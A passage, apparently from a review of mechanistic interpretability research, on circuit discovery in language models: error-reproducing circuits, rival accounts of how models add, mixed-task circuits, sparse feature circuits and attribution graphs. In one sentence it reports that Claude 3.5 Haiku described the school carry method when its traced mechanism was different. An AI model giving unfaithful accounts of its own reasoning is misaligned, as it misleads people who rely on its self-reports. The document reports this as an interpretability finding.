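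In other settings, margins explain much more of the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder of two sets of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. The gap reversed when the comparison was limited to correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors, of which the circuit matched only 46.7%. Gemma's gap on the easier set persisted, at 15 to 21 points for circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

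On the Python documentation task, a small transformer has to name a function's next argument from 14 options. With mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. With resampling, it reproduced 66.3% of each. However, a small gap between the two rates is not necessarily a good sign. For the manually found circuit on the same task, resampling reduced the gap from 41 to 8 points mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

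### Putting the mistakes back

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the published circuit was missing. That circuit keeps each head active at only one kind of position, such as the repeated name or the end of the prompt. Their search could add any head at any of 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. It favoured additions that reproduced the model's mistakes, and penalised larger circuits and any loss of agreement with the model's correct answers. It selected 63 additions.

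On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit, a gain of 137. The share of the model's correct choices that it reproduced fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, a loss of 106. On a second set of new prompts, that share fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set when selecting the additions.

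A larger circuit might reproduce more mistakes just because it contains more of the model, so Zhang and colleagues tested random additions of matching structure. With these, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. The improvement could also have come from a general bias towards the repeated name. But raising that name's logit by a fixed amount in the original circuit, until correct agreement fell to the expanded circuit's level, reproduced only 20.4% of the mistakes. Most of the improvement must therefore come from information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

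One mistake they traced occurs in the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small gives a higher probability to "Courtney". Some of the added heads pass on information about the object, "bone". This changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney", and therefore the signal they send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name.

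To test this account, Zhang and colleagues inserted only the changed part of the S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. This reproduced 120 of the 137 additional mistakes. They then replaced the information about the object with information from the same prompt with "snack" as the object, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. That corrected 107 of the 137. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but not all of it does. The experiments do not show which property of the object matters.

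The researchers found a second cause at the position of the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, so the name movers retrieve it less strongly and the negative name movers, which oppose it, retrieve it more strongly. In one prompt this makes the model choose "Vanessa" over "Katie". Inserting the changed keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the published circuit as duplicate-token heads, but only at the position of the repeated name, so a list of heads without positions would not show this omission.

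### Competence or behaviour

One can defend the published circuit as an account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name, just as a description of long division explains how a pupil gets correct answers without covering every mistake. The circuit does well by this standard, since it matches nearly all of the model's correct choices with mean ablation. The traced mistakes also run through the S-inhibition heads and name movers much as Wang and colleagues described. The retained heads have the roles attributed to them, but other parts of the model can pass them misleading information.

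The defence is weaker if the claim is that the model uses this particular method. Many methods give the same right answers, and mistakes can help to tell them apart. For example, a pupil's wrong sums can show that he forgets to carry. In the modular addition networks, the sums that failed on a single circle were good evidence for the pizza algorithm over the clock. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model makes a mistake cannot provide this kind of evidence or help predict when the model will fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reproducing the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

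The larger circuit comes closer to explaining the model's behaviour but is much more complex. It has 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26, and the researchers traced how the additions work for only some of the recovered mistakes. The three-step algorithm (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) does not involve the object.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* provides further evidence that the object matters. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts about "the keys" but on only 7.5% of prompts with seven other objects. The study let the model continue freely and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas the circuit only covers the choice between two names. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% in five randomly generated sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was strongly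 active on the failed prompts and nearly inactive on the others, but it does not explain the failures. When the researchers removed it, the model's accuracy on the prompts about "the keys" fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%.

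## Tasks that a model does in more than one way

Researchers who searched for the indirect-object circuit assumed that GPT-2 small handles all such sentences the same way, and most top-down searches involve a similar assumption about their task. But a model learns to predict text, and nothing in its training makes it divide its work into the tasks that people name. For example, three research groups have explained how language models add, and each gave a different answer.

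### One sum in three accounts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studies the four basic arithmetic operations in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. In the circuit it describes, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLPs compute the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLPs were enough to keep faithfulness high, and most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". For 36 + 59, the neurons involved might include some for results in the nineties,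 some for an even number plus an odd one, and some for results that end in 5.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of heuristic. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. A prompt's numbers and right answer were enough to predict which neurons it would need. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from unrelated heuristics. The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. Prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, and these neurons supported the right answer only slightly less.

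Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they approximated the residual stream for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. The first term is a line that records size. Each period T adds a circle on which numbers repeat after T steps, and the line and circles together form a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

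| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The circle of period 100 nearly determines the answer, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on it. The circles with shorter periods separate these neighbours clearly, and the line can separate 95 from 195.

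To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in a representation of the right one. The model's real activation for the right number raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, a standard statistical compression of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. In their account, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two numbers' helices to the last position, MLPs 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

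Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses to answer 36 + 59, and found two parallel paths. On one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the two paths they found.

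### How far the accounts conflict

The accounts differ partly because each group chose to describe different things. A neuron that fires for even numbers has a period of 2, and one that fires for results ending in 5 has a period of 10, so both could be reading from a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with the helix's periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted ones and ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. In Haiku, the last-digit path resembles the circle of period 10, and the rough-size path resembles the line or a circle with a long period. These are only resemblances, because nobody has tested all three accounts on Haiku.

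The groups disagree about whether these pieces form one algorithm. Rotation by the trigonometric identities would work for any pair of numbers, whereas a collection of heuristics can fail on some pairs. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation, and that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three of their models use the clock. However, they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and this step would distinguish rotation from a set of heuristics with the same result. They also conceded that the clock could be one of several methods, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

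More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B partly reconciles the two views. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These neurons fall into clusters with different periods, and each cluster computes where the sum lies on one circle. A single neuron looks like a heuristic for a class of sums, but the clusters together can specify a number. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates this with 8 + 6. On the circle of period 5, the answer 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle of period 20 distinguishes 14 from those numbers.

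The same work describes this circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, and argues that finding it is a reason to trust the model on unseen sums. That seems too strong, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles tenfold to change answers by moving the sum's position on them. They took this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and found that changing the units group changed only the units digit of the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into explanations based on algorithms and explanations based on heuristics, and tries to connect the two.

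The search methods may have contributed to the disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic after inspecting the neurons, and acknowledged that human categories had shaped the list. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock algorithm from earlier work and included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. Both accounts passed causal tests, but neither group tested its account directly against the other's. This kind of comparison distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm in the constant-attention network described earlier.

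### One circuit from two tasks

An automated search may not reveal that a model uses several mechanisms for one task. Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrated this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. For example, if box D holds a key and box C holds a rose, the answer for box D is "key". They used EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

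| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit made for each task is nearly useless for the other, so the model must do the two tasks in substantially different ways. Yet the circuit from the mixture scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who did not know about the mixture would see one small, faithful circuit and might look for a single algorithm behind it.

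The overlap in edges confirms that the search had combined two circuits. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The researchers found similar results with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other search methods.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determines the answer. For example, an indirect-object sentence could have three names instead of two, or single letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on the related variants. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

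Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A circuit may transfer in only one direction because one variant needs everything the other needs and more. For example, a circuit from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit from sums of two failed on sums of three. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. These pairs involved indirect objects and entity binding, and none involved addition or completing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform.

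The totals are weaker evidence about tasks in general than they seem, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding. Many of its variants differ only in which item the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for prompts about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. But the loss was gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared between 60% and 76% of their combined edges, compared with 41% for the first and eighth. The model could be using the same mechanisms at every position in a changing balance, so eight circuits need not mean eight mechanisms. Rai and colleagues cite separate work by Gur-Arieh and others that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier researchers had described one circuit.

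### Grouping the examples first

Rai, Geva and Yao propose sorting the examples into groups before searching for circuits. Their method keeps each edge's scores on different examples separate instead of averaging them. For each example, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score and compresses this pattern into 20 numbers. It then groups examples with similar patterns, and an ordinary search finds one circuit per group.

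This method separated examples of different tasks without using task labels. On a mixture of indirect-object and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For four of these pairs, the circuits from different groups were clearly faithful to different variants. A random split of the examples gave this result for two of the seven.

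For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split, so it works best where the difference is large enough for a researcher to find by comparing circuits from the two variants. When looking for variants within a task, the researchers also had to specify the number of groups, because the automatic choice produced too many. The grouping depends on gradient-based scores, which only estimate what the model uses.

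Even when the grouping succeeds, someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common and decide which group a new example belongs to. Rai and colleagues therefore describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. The results also depend on the prompts, because the method can only find mechanisms that the model uses on at least one of them.

### Recurring parts and specific parts

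Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two assumptions behind the phrase "the circuit for a task". The first, consistency, is that most of the same parts matter from one example to the next. The second, specificity, is that these parts matter more for this task than for unrelated ones. A circuit can be faithful without having either property.

They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as

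reuse = average share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit

With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, median reuse was 88.6% using EAP-IG. With individual MLP neurons, it was 3.9%.

Li and Subramani measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a model lost on a task when they ablated that task's circuit with the average loss when they ablated the circuits for the other five tasks. Coarse circuits, made of heads and MLP blocks, were consistent, but the difference for them was only 0.7 percentage points, so ablating the circuit for an unrelated task did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference was 29.4 points for the finer-grained neuron circuits, which were specific but not consistent.

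The size of the units partly explains the coarse result. Gemma-2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% is about 23 components. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma-2 models in the study consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the 2B model has only 26. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, whatever the tasks. Ablating nearly all of a model's MLPs would also probably damage its performance on any task. Both points weaken the claim that different tasks share a mechanism, but they support Li and Subramani's argument that such circuits are too coarse to isolate one.

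Accurate circuits can still have low reuse among neurons. If a model adds with many heuristics, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 should matter for only some sums. The neurons in the circuits would then vary between examples even though the model always combined them in the same way. A list of the neurons used in at least half of the examples would omit most of this mechanism.

In a preliminary test on Gemma-2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so learned features did not solve the problem.

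The search method affected which components appeared in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the study with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the usual estimate with a different backward signal. They measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The broad contrast between coarse and fine circuits held with both methods.

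### Changing the examples

The same method can also find a different circuit when the examples of a task change slightly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and others in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found. Rai, Geva and Yao would look for several mechanisms behind such a change. Anani and colleagues instead suspect that the search has picked up quirks of the dataset, and they try to remove the unstable parts of the circuit.

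Their method repeats an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the dataset. It keeps a component only if nearly all the runs include it. If each run deletes an example with probability p, and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, the component is guaranteed to stay in the circuit after up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

additions, deletions or replacements in the original dataset. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, which protects against one change. Protection against five changes at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

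On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the stable circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. This suggests that many edges in the larger circuit were unnecessary for getting the right answers, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining edges describe the model. In an image classifier, Anani and colleagues found a separate circuit for each category and tested it on pictures of that category. On a set of difficult photographs, these circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full model. A circuit selected for crocodiles and tested only on crocodiles can score well by favouring that answer, so this result is little evidence of how the full classifier reaches its usual wrong answer.

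A circuit can stay the same across random samples of prompts even if the model uses more than one mechanism for the task. If half the prompts are additions and half are about boxes, most large samples will contain plenty of both. A search could then return the same combined circuit every time, and the stability guarantee would hold for a mixture of two mechanisms.

### General-purpose parts

Li and Subramani consider a more favourable reading of their results, in which models may develop operations that serve many tasks and may help them handle new ones. On this view, the overlap between circuits reflects how the model works, and it is a mistake to expect a separate circuit for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two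 attended to the tokens relevant to each task. The researchers did not work out what the MLP blocks do.

Overlap between two circuits is poor evidence on its own that the tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and others, cited by Li and Subramani, found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. Both tasks might use one algorithm, or every task might need those heads. Ablation cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because removing heads that every task needs would also damage both of these tasks.

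Moving specific information between tasks is a better test, and shared addition passes it reasonably well. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They proposed that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition mechanism and then converts 14 to February, rather than using the clock algorithm, which would rotate around the circle of 12 on which the model represents months. When they copied the part of the layer-18 activation that carries the result from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model generally answered "February". When they copied from the month question into a sum, it output 14, or sometimes 114, in most cases. The model also uses the same 28 neurons for questions about weekdays and hours.

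Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is also active outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. A researcher who started with a dataset of written sums would have no reason to include such a citation.

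The month questions also show that a model can do the shared part of a task correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". Feucht and colleagues took the intermediate result from month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied it into an ordinary sum. The model then output the correct total (30, in this example) in 63% of cases, so it had usually added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

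## Subject–verb agreement and a biased classifier: circuits of learned features

Attention heads and MLP blocks take part in so many tasks that a circuit made of them reveals little about what a model computes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. They wanted to explain behaviour whose mechanism nobody had guessed beforehand, so they needed small units that a person could label after finding them. They began with Pythia-70M, an open six-layer model with 70 million parameters, and added Gemma-2 2B in the version published a year later (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

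### Features and errors as nodes

The weighted sum of features that a sparse autoencoder produces only approximates the activation x. A constant b and an error term ε, which is everything the features fail to reproduce, make it exact:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia's embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. For Gemma, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders.

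Replacing x with the right-hand side leaves the model's output unchanged. Marks and colleagues could therefore treat every feature and every error, at each token position, as a node in the original model's graph, but some of these nodes have no label.

They then estimated each node's effect with attribution patching. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure is the difference between the log probabilities of a plural and a singular verb. As an invented example, suppose a plural-noun feature has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the measure rises by 0.2 per unit of strength. The feature's estimated effect is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. As in EAP-IG, the researchers averaged several gradients (here ten), because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

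They averaged each node's effect over all pairs and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold, such as 0.1, in absolute value. They selected edges similarly, scoring each edge by the effect that its first node has on the output through its direct influence on the second, with the nodes in between held fixed.

### Agreement across a distracting noun

"The girls that the teacher sees" should continue with "have", although the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular. Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left 86 nodes in Pythia's circuit, so that the diagram would be small enough to label. At "girls", some features detect that the subject is plural. One path leads from these to features that promote plural verbs in general. On a second path, features detect the start of the relative clause at "that" and its end at "sees". Attention moves information about the subject's number to "sees",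 where it helps to select "have".

Gemma's circuit has 223 nodes and a similar structure. It also contains features that track whether a phrase's main noun is singular or plural. One of them is active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on singular phrases inside it, so it carries the information that the main noun is plural past the distracting noun.

The circuits for sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as those beginning "The secretaries near the cars", share over 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits. The circuits are drawn from hundreds of thousands of features in Pythia and over a million in Gemma, so this overlap cannot be an accident of having few components, as it could be for circuits made of whole MLP blocks. It is good evidence that each model handles the two constructions in much the same way.

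However, both diagrams have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the models' preference for the right verb. They also include error nodes, which the researchers could label only by their position in the graph. Circuits chosen for faithfulness recovered most of the preference on new sentences with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma, on average over four kinds of sentence. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half.

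The comparison favours features because an error node counts as a single node, even though it is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage. Also removing the residual stream errors severely limited how faithful a circuit could be, however many features it contained. The tests also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

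The errors alone were not enough to produce the behaviour either. Ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's preference for the right verb, even with every error left in place. The features therefore contain information the model needs for agreement, but they do not capture enough of the model's activity to replace that activity.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues used feature labels to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on each language model's internal activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

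The researchers used only the biased training data to find a circuit for each classifier, with 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They inspected each feature's most strongly activating texts and its effect on the output to judge whether it was relevant to profession. For example, one feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they set it to zero. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they set 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the final classification layer on the same biased data.

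The table gives percentages on the balanced test data, with Pythia first and Gemma second. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
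| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Features selected with balanced data removed | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
| Neurons selected with balanced data removed | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

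Removing the chosen features almost eliminated the classifiers' dependence on gender. It also made the Gemma classifier worse at predicting profession, but retraining fixed this without restoring the bias. Both retrained classifiers performed similarly to those trained on balanced data.

This is stronger evidence than a labelled diagram, which can look convincing even if its labels are wrong. The researchers used only the labels to choose which features to remove, then tested the classifier on data that separated two explanations of its success. If many labels had been wrong, the classifier would have kept its bias or lost its ability to recognise professions. The random removals show that ablating just any 55 features would not have helped.

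The experiment is stronger evidence for the feature labels than for the circuit's account of how features interact. It used only the circuit's nodes, so it would have given the same result even if every edge were wrong. The researchers had also created the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for, whereas the method is meant for cases where nobody does.

A simpler method did nearly as well. It trained a classifier only on each biography's similarity to 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% for Pythia and 86.7% for Gemma. This method requires someone to list in advance what should affect the classification, instead of recognising the features that should not and removing them.

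### What the features leave out

Marks and colleagues reported in 2024 that the errors of their Pythia autoencoders made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small error can make the model's predictions much worse. In the fourth layer's residual stream, the features reproduced 96% of the variance, but replacing the real activation with this reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.58, equivalent to lowering the geometric average probability of the correct next token by about 44%.

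Sharkey and colleagues consider error nodes an inadequate solution because these nodes contain "everything else". They cite work by Engels and others showing that a linear formula can predict much of an error's size and direction from the original activation. The errors therefore have structure that the autoencoders systematically miss. Better autoencoders should help, and Marks and colleagues found that circuits from better ones assigned less of the total effect to error nodes.

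The features can also be poor units for a circuit because of feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. For example, "plural noun" might split into plural people, plural animals and plural objects. The search can then miss a mechanism. If a plural feature with an average effect of 0.3 splits into four, each active on a quarter of the sentences, then each has an average effect of 0.075, and a threshold of 0.1 removes them all.

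In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of its own examples because a more specific feature fires instead. The penalty on feature activity encourages this. If the word "girls" activates a "plural" feature with strength 3 and a "girl" feature with strength 4, the total activity is 7. If those two features are at right angles, a single "girls" feature pointing in their combined direction can reproduce the same activation with a strength of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. After training, the "plural" feature may therefore be inactive on "girls", and someone who trusts its label would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the plural. Sharkey and colleagues take such problems as a sign that sparsity is an imperfect guide to interpretability, though they note that researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a problem.

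Human labels add their own uncertainty. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of Pythia's features from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62 and those from the classifier's circuit averaged 82, while neurons averaged between 30 and 36. The raters often described a feature by its topic and overlooked its grammatical role, which is what matters for agreement.

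### Circuits without a chosen task

Marks and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of task. They grouped pieces of text by what happened inside Pythia as it predicted the next word, and found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was always "to". Its circuit contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("asked to") and one for objects that can come in between ("asked us to"). The researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the circuit's features, but could not have done so from a single faithfulness score. They presented only selected examples, however, and described how to evaluate the groups and circuits as an open problem.

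A project that David describes in a LessWrong post tried to fully explain single predictions with the same kind of search, and failed. The team applied the gradient-based method to GPT-2 small on five prompts and examined the feature with the largest effect on each prediction. This feature clearly promoted the model's top answer in only two cases: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", where the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. Even in the two successful cases, the features further back did not help explain the prediction. Most had no clear meaning, and one seemed to concern casual exclamations.

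Five prompts are a small sample, and the team judged success by inspection. The task was also harder than subject–verb agreement. Comparing two sentences that differ only in the subject's number cancels out everything else the model is doing, but the graph for a single prompt includes all of it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the agreement circuits, but it counts against the hope that labelled features make any prediction readable. David blames autoencoders that approximate each layer separately and expects cross-layer transcoders to do better, but the project did not test this on GPT-2 small.

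### Back to ordinary neurons

The case for learned features rested partly on the finding that circuits of neurons have to be very large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier researchers had looked for neurons in the wrong place. An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons treated each number in that output as a neuron, but each number combines the activations of all the neurons, and the output, like the residual stream, has no preferred axes. The axes of the activations before the multiplication are preferred, for the same reason as in InceptionV1.

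Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Using the activations before the matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced averaged gradients with relevance patching, which simplifies the calculation greatly by fixing attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear response at their values for the prompt. Relevance patching needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to circuits of autoencoder features. Neurons were also competitive in two Gemma-2 models.

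These circuits need no error nodes and no training, since the neurons are the model's own parts. However, the nodes are all in MLPs and the attention layers keep running during the tests, so the 200 neurons do not show which attention heads carry the subject's number to the verb.

A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. Some neurons in the agreement circuit have fairly clear roles, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another responds in one direction to plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, in the opposite direction to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The edges are even harder to interpret because the researchers needed about 100,000 of them for a faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

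They had more success with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron associated with capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Because the neurons were hand-picked, the six groups do not fully explain the answer, but these interventions show that single neurons can have specific and predictable effects.

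Small circuits are therefore no longer a good reason to prefer learned features. The remaining reason is that features may be easier to label, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seemed. The neurons that people rated as hard to interpret and those that failed in the classifier experiment included values from layer outputs and the residual stream, where Arora and colleagues would not expect clear meanings. A fairer test would be to repeat the classifier experiment with neurons measured before the output matrix and check whether people can pick out the ones that respond to gender.

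## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In two papers published in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to explain single predictions on a much larger scale than the project on GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the previous October. They started from one prompt and one output token and worked back to the features that produced the token.

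### Building an attribution graph

The first step was to train a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here ŷ(l) is the reconstructed MLP output at layer l, a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W(k→l) holds the directions in which those features write to layer l. A feature's activation is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. For Haiku, an average of about 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

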